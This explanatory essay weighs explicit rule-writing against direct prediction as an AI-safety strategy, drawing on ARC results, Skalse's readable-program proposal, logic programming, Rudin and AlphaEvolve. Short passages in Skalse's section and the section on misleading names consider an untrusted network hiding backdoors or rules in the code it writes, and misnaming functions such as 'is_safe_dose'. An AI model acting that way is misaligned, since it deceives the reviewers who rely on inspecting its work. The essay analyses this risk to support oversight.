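# Explicit rules versus direct prediction as a question of AI safety

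## Writing a rule or predicting the answer

Learning from a few examples means using a small number of inputs and their correct outputs to work out the output for a new input. Computer systems do this in two ways. In induction, a system writes an explicit rule (a program, a logical formula or a sentence that states how inputs map to outputs) and then applies it to the new input. In direct prediction, known technically as transduction, a system uses the examples to produce the answer without writing a rule.

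The choice matters for AI safety because nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to understand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) opens with the problem that developers keep building more powerful systems without fully understanding how those systems will behave in unfamiliar situations. Written rules might offer a way around this, because people may be able to read, test and correct a program that a network wrote even if nobody can follow what happens inside the network. Researchers disagree about how well this would work.

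Case and Danger (2026) point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the word "induction" has several meanings. Computer scientists use it for what philosophers call abduction, which is finding the theory that best accounts for some data. Philosophers use it for the inference that what has always happened will happen again, and mathematicians use it for a form of deduction. In the dispute about rules and predictions, the word has the computer scientists' meaning.

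### The two methods defined

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, gave the distinction a precise form. They write x_train and y_train for the example inputs and outputs, x_test for the new input and y_test for its correct output. An inductive system looks for a function f such that

`f(x_train) = y_train`

and then answers with f(x_test). A transductive system never constructs f. It consists of a neural network t that assigns a probability to each possible output,

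`t(y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test)`

where the upright bar means "given". Its answer is the output with the highest probability, or the best one that an approximate search turns up.

A neural network can either write a rule or predict the answer directly, so this division differs from the familiar one between hand-written software and neural networks. Li and colleagues trained one version of the language model Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, to write Python functions and another to write outputs. Both versions are equally opaque inside, but the inductive one produces a program that people can examine without examining the network.

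At test time the inductive network generates many candidate functions. The system runs each one on the example inputs, discards any that fail to reproduce the example outputs, and picks at random among the remaining functions' answers for the new input. This method, called program search, includes a check that direct prediction lacks, but it gives no answer when every candidate fails. A transductive network always gives an answer, but nobody can check it against the examples because it is for a different input.

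### Reverse or sort

Suppose a system receives two examples. The list [1,2,3] becomes [3,2,1], and [2,5,7] becomes [7,5,2]. Both "reverse the list" and "sort from largest to smallest" fit these examples. The system then receives a new input, [2,3,1].

| Input | Reverse the list | Sort descending |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [3,2,1] | [3,2,1] |
| [2,5,7] | [7,5,2] | [7,5,2] |
| [2,3,1] | [1,3,2] | [3,2,1] |

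In the programming language Python each rule takes one line. Reversal is `x[::-1]` and sorting is `sorted(x, reverse=True)`. (A hurried reader could trip over the word `reverse` in the sorting program, where it only means "largest first".)

A reader of the reversal program can see that it never compares one number with another. Its output depends only on position, so the reader can predict the result for a list of any length, including lists that nobody has tried. A reader of the sorting program can see that its output depends only on the size of the numbers. Someone who has both programs can also work out that they agree only on lists that already run from smallest to largest. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and the programs disagree on five of them. Both examples happened to be ascending, so they could not show which program was right. The reader can then ask whoever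 supplied the examples what the output for [2,3,1] should be, and change one line if the program gets it wrong.

If the right rule was sorting and the system chose reversal, the result is a consistent but wrong rule, which reproduces every example but fails on a new input. Program search cannot filter it out, because the filter uses only the examples. Someone has to think of the alternative, which is easy when both programs are one line long but may not be when they are two hundred lines long.

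Without the programs, the reader sees only the answer. If it is [3,2,1], the system may have sorted the list, or it may have copied the output of the first example, which is also [3,2,1]. If the answer is [1,3,2], the system may have reversed the list or swapped the first and last numbers, which gives the same result for three numbers but a different one for four. The reader can't tell from either answer what the system would do with [4,9,3,1].

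A tester can keep the two examples fixed and give a direct predictor hundreds of new lists, including [2,3,1], which would show whether it reverses or sorts. If every output is sorted, the tester has decent grounds to expect the next one to be sorted too. But "it sorts" is the tester's own hypothesis about the predictor, and it may fail on longer lists, negative numbers or repeats. The system has stated no rule for anyone to examine. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes transduction as working "without ever forming a reusable rule", so each new input requires a new computation.

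### The puzzles behind much of the evidence

Much of the evidence on the two methods comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet first published in 2019. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and asks the test taker to apply the same transformation to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a task has at least two example pairs and typically three, the grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible values per cell, and the test taker gets two attempts at each answer. Every task follows a different logic, so nobody can prepare the rules in advance. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only concepts that children acquire by about the age of four, such as what counts as an object and how to count. Two people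 who tried the original private test tasks scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, usually combines two or more hidden rules in one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the private test. A year later, four teams had passed 85% and the winner had reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games. An agent receives a grid and a set of permitted actions, and has to learn the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on these games under the standard set-up, and 100% with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. There is now little doubt that machines can solve such puzzles, but it is still unclear how they arrive at their answers. Li and colleagues found that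 inductive and transductive networks solve largely different ARC tasks.

Results on ARC deserve some caution because its tasks are designed so that the examples determine the answer, which means there is always a rule to find. In many tasks outside ARC, there may be no rule.

### Four properties inside the word "inspectable"

Case and Danger describe the reasoning of their own rule-writing system as "100% interpretable and verifiable". People who favour explicit rules often make similar claims and call such rules inspectable, meaning that someone other than the author can examine them. The word conflates four properties that a rule can have separately: a person can read it, a machine can execute it, it produced the answer, and someone can prove things about it.

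How well someone understands a written rule depends on what they already know as well as on the rule. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose programs to explain labelled examples, and logged every proposal. For the task of identifying prime numbers, the proposals began with tricks about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method from number theory. A mathematician will recognise that program, but someone without the background can read the same few lines of arithmetic on remainders and have no idea why they work.

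A person can run a rule without understanding it. Someone who cannot follow a long program can still choose inputs, run it and look at the outputs. A rule can also be readable but impossible to run, as "put the big ones first" is for a computer until somebody decides what counts as big. Running a rule on past data has limits too. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes agents that can write a Python model of an ARC-AGI-3 game and replay their recorded moves through it. In one comparison, using Claude Opus 4.8, some agents had their models repaired automatically after every failed replay. Their models became much more accurate, yet these agents scored 83.07 for efficiency relative to human players, against 88.49 for agents that could request a model when they needed one. The gap is weak evidence, because each policy was run only once and every policy averages above 98 with newer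 models. The explanation for the gap matters more than its size: a model can reproduce every past frame and still be wrong about what the player is supposed to achieve.

A rule is faithful if it produced the answer. When a system runs a program and returns the output, the rule is faithful by construction, but many systems don't guarantee this. The agents in *Tycho* may write a model of the game and then choose a move without consulting it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, in which several agents write and test programs and another component then revises the candidate outputs. Once that component has changed a grid, the program no longer fully accounts for it. In the list puzzle, running the stated rule can expose some unfaithful rules but not others. If a system answers [3,2,1]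 and attaches the rule "reverse the list", running the rule gives [1,3,2], which reveals the mismatch. If the system copied [3,2,1] from the first example and attached "sort descending", running the rule on that input gives the same answer, so the copying goes undetected. Reasons that a model states in words have the same problem.

Unlike testing, a proof covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a program satisfies its specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the sorting program, one could prove that the output never rises from left to right and contains exactly the numbers in the input. Together, these conditions fully define descending order. Reversing a list also keeps all its numbers, so without the first condition the reversal program would satisfy the specification too. A valid proof would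 then not guarantee that the program sorts the list.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python controllers for hot rolling in a simulated steel mill, where a machine presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. An automatic audit proved key safety properties for all 174 controllers. The best of them still stalled under operating conditions outside the range of the search, because no specification required the controller to make progress. The specifications also covered the controller's actions but not the resulting forces. Across 81 test cases, the best controller exceeded force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple hand-written one. The proofs were correct for the properties the researchers specified, but calling a controller "verified" is incomplete without saying what the specifications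 covered.

A direct predictor offers much less on this list. Anyone with access can run it on as many inputs as they like, but it gives them no rule to read. Nobody can therefore check whether a stated rule produced the answer, and the kind of audit that Siboni and colleagues ran on their Python controllers does not apply to neural controllers.

### What "safer" means

In this dispute, a method is safer if people can find its errors and unintended behaviour before these do harm. Suppose the numbers in the list puzzle are urgency scores in an emergency department, and staff want the most urgent patient at the top. The two examples come from mornings when patients arrived, by chance, in rising order of urgency. A system that reverses the list will work until the scores arrive in a different order. On [2,3,1], it puts the least urgent patient first. Anyone who read `x[::-1]` beforehand could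 have seen that the program never compares the scores.

Safety in this sense differs from accuracy. A direct predictor that sorts 999 of every 1,000 lists correctly may count as less safe than a program that makes more mistakes, if people can tell in advance where the program will fail but not where the predictor will. Even a program that is safe by this definition needs to be inspected, because a fault that people could find does just as much damage if they don't look for it.

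Supporters of explicit rules think that where errors matter, a system should have to state its rule so that people can read, run and correct it before relying on it. Sceptics expect that rules able to do what large neural networks do would be just as opaque. John Wentworth's essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that much of the apparent clarity of explicit models comes from the English labels on their variables, which play no part in the calculation. Others would combine the methods, as Li and colleagues did with a system that first searches for a program and predicts the answer directly if no program fits the examples.

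## The case for requiring an explicit rule

In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argues for explicit rules by contrasting mathematical proofs with chess moves. Mathematicians can accept a proof from someone they do not trust because they can check every step themselves, but to know that a suggested chess move is good, a player must either trust whoever suggested it or be strong enough to judge it. Much of what people want from advanced AI resembles the chess move, because they want it to outperform them in areas such as engineering and politics, where they may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. They also want automation, which saves little work if someone has to check every output.

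### Trusting the program instead of the network

Skalse lists three ways to gain trust in a neural network's answer. People can verify the answer, but only for problems where they are able to. They can establish that the network itself is trustworthy by studying its inner workings, proving things about it or red-teaming it (deliberately trying to make it fail). Or they can learn enough about training to trust the network it produces. Skalse suggests a fourth way, in which the network writes a readable program and the program gives the answers.

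```
Usual:     training → network → answer
Proposed:  training → network → readable program → answer
```

People who have checked a chess program and concluded that it is sound could rely on its moves, even if they are bad at chess themselves and do not trust the network that wrote the program.

Skalse's main example is medical advice. Suppose developers want a language model that never recommends homeopathy, however a patient phrases the question. Training it on human feedback and red-teaming it could make them fairly sure, but not very sure, because nobody can try every input or follow what all the numbers inside the network do. Skalse would have the model write an expert system instead, a program that reaches its advice through explicit rules. In the simplest design, every rule ends in a treatment from a fixed list, so checking that homeopathy is not on the list is enough to show that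 the program will never recommend it to any patient.

That guarantee is real but narrow, like the proofs about the steel-mill controllers. It rules out one treatment but doesn't show that the program selects the right one.

Expert systems are an old idea, and Skalse thinks their main problem was the labour needed to build them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years. A fleet of language models might do the equivalent of a thousand years of programming over a weekend. This is mostly a hope. When a commenter asked for a hard task on which an expert system would be more robust than a small trained network, Skalse had no example.

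Skalse accepts rules that lack a deep justification. "When solving a maze, start from the end" is good advice that people can follow and reason about, even if the only support for it is that it usually works. A program made of many such rules would count as readable as long as each rule made sense.

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do the job of a chief executive, but argues that this uncertainty should not favour the alternatives. If no such program can exist, then researchers who hope to make neural networks fully understandable will also fail, because a full explanation of a network that could run a company would itself amount to a readable program for running one. A commenter on the essay added that producing an explained program that performs about as well as a given network can't be harder than explaining the network itself, because a fully explained network is already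 such a program.

This argument works against people who reject explicit rules but expect to understand networks completely. It is weaker against those who expect to understand networks only partially, or who doubt that either project will succeed. Skalse also accepts that a model may be unable to write a program for everything it can do, just as people cannot write programs for all their own skills.

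### An author that might hide flaws

Another commenter asked how anyone could use an opaque and possibly dangerous system to write the safe one. Skalse answers that people do not need to know whether the system is safe if they can check its work, as they would check a proof. Skalse concedes that in practice the network must at least write the program without hiding backdoors that readers cannot detect, but expects this to be much easier to arrange than full trust in an AI that acts independently. Writing software is a limited task, and a network could do it without lasting goals of its own.

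The concession weakens the comparison with proofs. A proof comes with a statement of what it establishes, and a careful checker goes through every step, but a program comes with no such statement. Someone who inspects the medical program for homeopathy may overlook a rule that doubles a dose for patients with one rare combination of symptoms, and a hostile author could hide it where readers are unlikely to look. People therefore still have to trust the network for every property they haven't checked, although a flaw in the program is at least somewhere a reader could find it.

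### What logic programs offer

The preference for explicit rules is much older than language models. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who in 1977 wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that people would keep control of them. The overview describes a common view that logic-based systems are easier to inspect than statistical ones, but leaves open whether this holds for a system with 100,000 rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) makes the stronger claim that even a complicated machine-written logic program is easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

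Inductive logic programming is a way of learning such programs from examples. Cerna (2026), in *Inductive Logic Programming at Scale*, illustrates it with a family. The system receives facts such as `mom(a,b)`, which means that a is the mother of b. It also receives four pairs of people who are grandparent and grandchild, and one pair who are not. It then looks for a program that produces the four pairs from the facts and leaves out the fifth. One program that works is

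`grandparent(X,Y) if parent(X,Z) and parent(Z,Y)`

where a parent is a mother or a father. The rule applies to any other family whose parents are on record.

*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) compares inductive logic programming with deep learning on six properties relevant to safety.

| Property | Inductive logic programming | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
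| Specifying the model | Users add a requirement as a logical statement | Users mostly add a penalty, which training can trade off against other aims |
| Robustness to changed input | Renaming symbols or repeating examples does not change the learned program | Networks often tolerate small changes but fail on ones designed to fool them |
| Control over inductive bias (what the learner assumes when it generalises) | Users limit the length and form of programs | Users choose the network's architecture, but nobody understands well which solutions training favours |
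| Verification | A computer can often check a requirement easily | Exact methods cope with only thousands of units |
| Editing afterwards | Users add or remove a clause | Users retrain, with little control over what else changes |
| Transparency | People read the program | People rely on separate explanations |

Each advantage has limits. Users can impose only requirements that they can write in logic, and Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone could write human values that way, because values depend on context and people disagree about them. Some systems that tolerate noisy data take account of requirements given as examples but don't strictly enforce them, and systems that search incompletely may miss a program that meets the requirement. The systems are robust to changes in an example's wording, but if its meaning changes, such as from positive to negative, they may learn a completely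 different program. Even the order of the examples can affect which program some systems find first.

The more tightly users control inductive bias by restricting the permitted programs, the closer they come to writing the answer by hand, and they may exclude the right program by mistake. Verification seems to work better for logic programs in practice, but the general problem is NP-hard for both methods, so no known procedure is fast in every case. To verify a requirement, a computer starts from the assumption that the requirement fails and searches for a contradiction. For example, to confirm that the family program counts every mother's mother as a grandparent, it starts from the assumption that some mother's mother is not a grandparent, which contradicts the program's rule.

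There is little evidence on transparency. In a study with 16 participants, people who saw a logic program could apply a concept they had failed to work out from examples, but more complex programs helped them less. A system can also invent intermediate concepts. It might give "parent" a meaningless name such as `p1`, and the reader would have to work out what it meant. John Wentworth's objection that much of the clarity of explicit models comes from their English labels applies to such programs.

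The largest caveat is that inductive logic programming has limited capabilities. It needs neat symbolic data, and Leech and colleagues found that it performed far worse than neural networks on almost every task, including in areas of chemistry where it had once done well. They suspected that neglect explained part of the gap, since they counted about 130 researchers in the field worldwide, compared with some 420 at a single deep-learning laboratory. Systems that combined it with neural networks looked likely to lose most of its safety advantages.

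Most of these advantages depend on a restricted logical language, so they don't necessarily carry over to the Python programs that Skalse proposes having a language model write. People can still read and edit such a program, but general-purpose code is harder to verify, and the language model's bias toward certain programs lies inside the network, where users can't set it. Leech and colleagues also propose a more modest use for logic, in which people supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, the system suggests a readable rule that separates them, and people correct the rule before imposing it on another learning system.

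### Judging a hypothesis before extending it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a related scheme, called learning the prior, for questions whose answers people cannot check. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. A prior is a judgement of how plausible a hypothesis is before seeing the data. Christiano worries that neural networks have the wrong prior. They may favour hypotheses that people would consider absurd, and may learn one of these even when a sensible hypothesis also fits the training data.

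Barnes's example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. The labels are consistent with both "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the bottom half of the picture is white, it is a husky". The second rule is wrong because it fails on a husky standing on grass. People would reject it immediately, even if they had never seen a husky.

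The scheme searches for a written hypothesis z with the highest score:

`score(z) = log P(z) + sum of log P(y | x, z)`

P(z) is how plausible people find the hypothesis z. P(y | x, z) is the probability that people would give label y to picture x if they assumed z was true, and the sum runs over all the labelled pictures. The two husky hypotheses do equally well on the sum, so the choice between them depends on how plausible people find each one. No one could assess every hypothesis in a large search, so neural networks learn to imitate both kinds of human judgement.

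People then use the winning hypothesis to label a sample of new pictures, including some with huskies on grass, and another network learns to imitate those labels. This network gives the final answers by direct prediction, but only for the kind of picture that people have already labelled. People do the risky part, generalizing from snow to grass, themselves, using a hypothesis they have read.

The dog example stands in for harder cases, in which developers may want to ask a future system about matters on which it has more information than any person. They can train it only on questions that people can answer, so it may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has the information to give a better one. A written hypothesis would pass on what the system had learned from the data, and people could judge it and apply it themselves. The hypothesis would get a high score only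 if people who used it predicted the data well, so it could not be just a story attached to the answer.

The scheme shares an aim with Skalse's proposal, but people apply the hypothesis, so they must be able to understand it, and it does not have to run on a computer. Barnes regards making it understandable as the central difficulty. A text containing everything a vision network has learned about dogs would be extremely long, and nobody knows how to put what a network has learned about protein folding into words. Searching over long texts is also hard. Barnes considers using an annotated neural network as the hypothesis, with notes such as "this neuron detects dog ears". But a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would fit the training pictures just as well, so people would have to notice that the label was false.

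Barnes describes the scheme as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* also stresses that many details remained to be worked out. Even in a working version, labelling a random sample can show that the final network is usually right, but may miss a harmful answer that it gives once in a million questions.

### Recovering short programs from examples

All these proposals require a system that can find a good rule. Singhal and colleagues tested whether language models can find one from a few examples.

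Learning theory gives a reason to expect that few examples are enough when the right program is short. If a program of L characters, drawn from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, reproduces the labels of m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs satisfies

`error ≤ (L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)) / m`

For a program of 100 characters in a 128-symbol alphabet, about 5,000 examples would keep the error below 10% with 95% confidence. Finding the program is difficult because even strings of ten characters number about 1.2 × 10²¹, too many to try one by one. A language model can skip nearly all of them by proposing programs that look like sensible explanations of the data.

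Each of the 13 main tasks was to answer a yes-or-no question about a long input, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. Singhal and colleagues gave the language model 100 labelled examples and had it propose up to five Python programs. They ran these on another 100 labelled examples and kept the program with the fewest errors. The model received no feedback on its proposals. They then measured accuracy on 10,000 new inputs. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing would score about 50%. In the prime-number task, every non-prime ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a program could not succeed just by spotting even numbers and multiples of five.

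The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking with tools for running code, produced programs that scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. For five tasks, the table compares these programs with the same model's direct label predictions and with the best of several smaller networks trained on all 200 examples.

| Task | Program | Same model, direct prediction | Best network trained from scratch | Best fine-tuned network |
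|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even count) of ten hidden positions | 100% | 79.0% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Correctly nested brackets | 100% | 59.0% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 62.0% | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| Parity of a cryptographic hash | 50.1% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

The trained networks had between one and two billion parameters and far less background knowledge than GPT-5-Thinking, so their results show little about whether requiring a rule helps. Comparing the two uses of GPT-5-Thinking is fairer because the model and its tools are the same, and asking for a program raised its score on primes from 62% to 100%. A smaller network trained from scratch on more data, 100,000 examples, and learned every training label but still scored only about 60% on new primes.

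Asking for a program was not enough. Without the tools, GPT-5-Thinking's programs scored 52.9% on primes, barely better than guessing. The model needed to run its drafts and see where they failed. That is a larger task than writing a program in one go, and it gives an untrustworthy model more room to plan than Skalse assumed in the reply. Every method failed on the hash task, because its function scrambles the input so thoroughly that examples reveal almost nothing about the rule.

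An explicit program can offer guarantees beyond a high test score. Choosing among five candidates takes far less data than searching all short programs. If one of the five gets all 100 validation labels right, its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. The same calculation would apply to a direct predictor, and an error rate below 5% could still mean thousands of mistakes in 100,000 answers. But the program for primes was the Miller–Rabin test, which never rejects a prime, and repeating its random checks can make the chance of accepting a non-prime as small as the user likes. This holds for numbers of any length, which no test score could show.

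Singhal and colleagues chose tasks that mostly have short, exact solutions and do not offer the method as a general replacement for deep learning. They expect the method to need more attempts or a more elaborate search when the right program is longer or less familiar to the model.

### High-stakes decisions

Courts and hospitals already use predictive models that the people affected cannot examine. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly, instead of black boxes explained by a separate model.

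Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched it could replace it. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. An explanation can also match the predictions but give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, which both correlate with race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone. A defendant would then be told that race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

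Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one. An algorithm called CORELS learned the following rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male: predict arrest within two years
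else if age is 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if more than three prior offences: predict arrest
else: predict no arrest
```

The rules CORELS produces are about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. The algorithm minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule, so with a penalty of 0.01 it adds a rule only if that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Anyone who reads the rules can see that being male counts against a 19-year-old, and can object.

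COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could follow the model if the company published it. The example is therefore a good argument for disclosure but reveals little about neural networks that nobody understands even with full access.

Rudin argues more broadly that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped far more, because it led the team to errors in the data. The results of Singhal and colleagues fit this claim. On five ordinary tabular datasets, covering subjects such as income and diabetes, their programs came within two percentage points of the best method.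 But each dataset had only 200 examples, which gave more complex methods little chance to do better. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, where an interpretable model is also harder to define.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists, so the strict version would come close to a ban, and they expect that black boxes would rarely qualify. Interpretable models also take more expertise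 and computation to build, but Rudin considers this less serious than the harm from a flawed decision.

### Seven lines in Google's data centres

Google has chosen readable code over a learned policy for commercial reasons. Its data centres must constantly assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, the memory goes to waste. The paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how a Google DeepMind system of the same name, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the best, found a seven-line function for ranking machines. For each machine, let c be the job's processor needs as a fraction of what is free, and m the same fraction for memory. The function is

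`score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)`

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score.

A reader can work out what this function does. If a job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take half the processor capacity but a tenth of the memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The function favours machines whose processor capacity and memory would be used up at similar rates, which avoids waste. The reader can also see that a job needing no memory would make the program divide by zero, a fault that might never turn up in tests on real jobs.

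Google tested the function in a simulator and on recent data that the search had not used, then rolled it out to all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The engineers preferred it to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error. They report that the code performed better and had "clear advantages in interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Google DeepMind (2025) repeated these reasons after the function had run for more than a year.

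This is good evidence that a large company valued readable code in a critical system, especially since it did not have to give up performance. It is weaker evidence that readability made the system safe. The function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so even a bad score cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine. The same check would have protected the system if a neural network had done the ranking.

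Google has since extended the approach. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has improved the rules by which the company's Spanner database reorganises stored data, cutting excess writing by 20%. It has also proposed a circuit for Google's AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called the design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of chips. Engineers can use a design they would not have thought of if they can verify that it computes the right function.

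## The case that explicit rules become just as opaque

Engineers can follow Google's scheduling function partly because they know c stands for processor needs and m for memory. The function contains only arithmetic on two numbers, and it would give the same scores if c and m measured something else. John Wentworth bases a general objection on this point in the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

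### Sprinklers, rain and random strings

Wentworth's example is a causal model, a diagram that shows what influences what. The season influences how much it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers both wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The model has only five labelled parts and a few arrows, so it looks about as readable as a model can be.

A computer that uses the model works only with five quantities and the links between them, not with their labels. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how well someone sleeps.

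| Influenced by | Pavement | Sleep | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | season | season | `kq7` |
| `kq7` | sprinkler | room temperature | `w2z` |
| `kq7` | rain | exercise | `b9f` |
| `w2z` and `b9f` | wet pavement | sleep quality | `h4m` |
| `h4m` | slipperiness | productivity next day | `t8c` |

With the random strings, the model has the same content as before, but nobody could tell what it is about.

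Wentworth agrees with the objection that a causal model was never meant to connect its symbols to the world, but replies that interpretability is about making that connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what that neuron stands for. To learn the same about a node labelled "tree", they would have to ignore the label and check whether the node tracks trees. Wentworth thinks people are no better at this for logical or causal models than for neural networks. The label may even do harm, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" believes they already know what the node means, whereas a reader of an unlabelled network can easily see that they don't.

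The argument is sound, but it covers less than the essay's title suggests. Someone who sees only the random strings can still work out that `kq7` affects `t8c` only through `h4m`. In the list puzzle, `x[::-1]` is just as clear after `x` is renamed, because Python defines the operation. The reader loses only the knowledge that the numbers are urgency scores. Labels matter most for rules about the world, such as Skalse's medical program. Checking that the word "homeopathy" is missing from its list of treatments proves little if the list includes a homeopathic pill under another name.

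It also matters who decided what a term means. In the rules that CORELS learned for predicting arrests, "prior offences" comes from court records, so people had settled its meaning before the algorithm ran. Nobody has settled the meaning of a quantity that a system creates as it learns. One commenter on the essay therefore attributed the opacity to learning, arguing that people could read a neural network if they chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the connections by hand. Another commenter noted that a learned causal model with a billion nodes would have no labels, since nobody would have time to write them.

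### Wishful names

The complaint about labels is older than modern neural networks and was first made about explicit programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his term for such names, "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, which is what they needed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding.

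Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts another of McDermott's examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as

`IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`

After one renaming this becomes `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". If every name goes, the line could be about hamburgers. The essay adds that names, once deleted, "don't grow back", because nothing else in the program contains what they meant. Wentworth's description of the labels as "suggestively-named LISP tokens" closely echoes this essay. (Lisp was the main programming language of early AI.)

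McDermott worried mostly about researchers who misled themselves. But if an untrusted network writes the program, as in Skalse's proposal, the network also chooses the names. A function called `is_safe_dose` might check only that the dose is a positive number. McDermott's test still works here and is very easy to run. A tool can replace every name with a meaningless one, and reviewers can see whether they still know what each function does. They then have to work out the meaning of every part from its behaviour, as interpretability researchers do with neurons, though a program usually has far fewer parts.

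### Five parts or a trillion

The best-known reply to Wentworth concerns the number of parts. It came from a commenter who agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong. Suppose a problem takes M unlabelled parameters as an explicit probabilistic model and N as a neural network. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the explicit model is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the explicit model is still a thousand times smaller, but nobody can understand either. The commenter expected explicit models to become harder to understand as they grew, because today's examples have a handful of parameters and a model with general intelligence would have billions, all inferred from data.

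Others in the discussion argued that the structure of an explicit probabilistic model helps even when people can't read its contents. Such a model produces its answers through a known procedure that combines many local pieces of information. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network worked this way inside, and with an explicit model they know how it works from the start. The known procedure also leaves less room for computations that nobody intended. This is a real advantage, but people can't learn what the system believes just by knowing how it reasons.

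A more optimistic commenter, who worked on such models, gave three examples of large symbolic systems that people understand: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but the commenter considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models.

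These examples refute the claim that large explicit models must be opaque. But people wrote them piece by piece and could describe what each piece did. A program found by automated search may not have such pieces. The examples also cover unusually orderly subjects. The commenter's opponent imagined an explicit model of everything a person knows, from "tires are usually black" to when a certain mathematical inequality is worth trying, and guessed that it might be a billion times more complicated than existing research examples. Nobody in the discussion could say how to attach English labels to the hunches of a physicist or of someone writing a great speech.

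### Is competence messy?

A commenter on Skalse's essay went further and suggested that intelligent behaviour may be too detailed and too dependent on rules of thumb for anyone to understand it except in outline. Every known example of general intelligence comes from a brain or a large trained network, and none from an expert system. Another commenter gave the example of a strong chess player, human or machine, who may favour positions with some odd feature only because such positions tend to win. However much of a top chess network people explained, they would keep finding choices whose only explanation was that they work on average.

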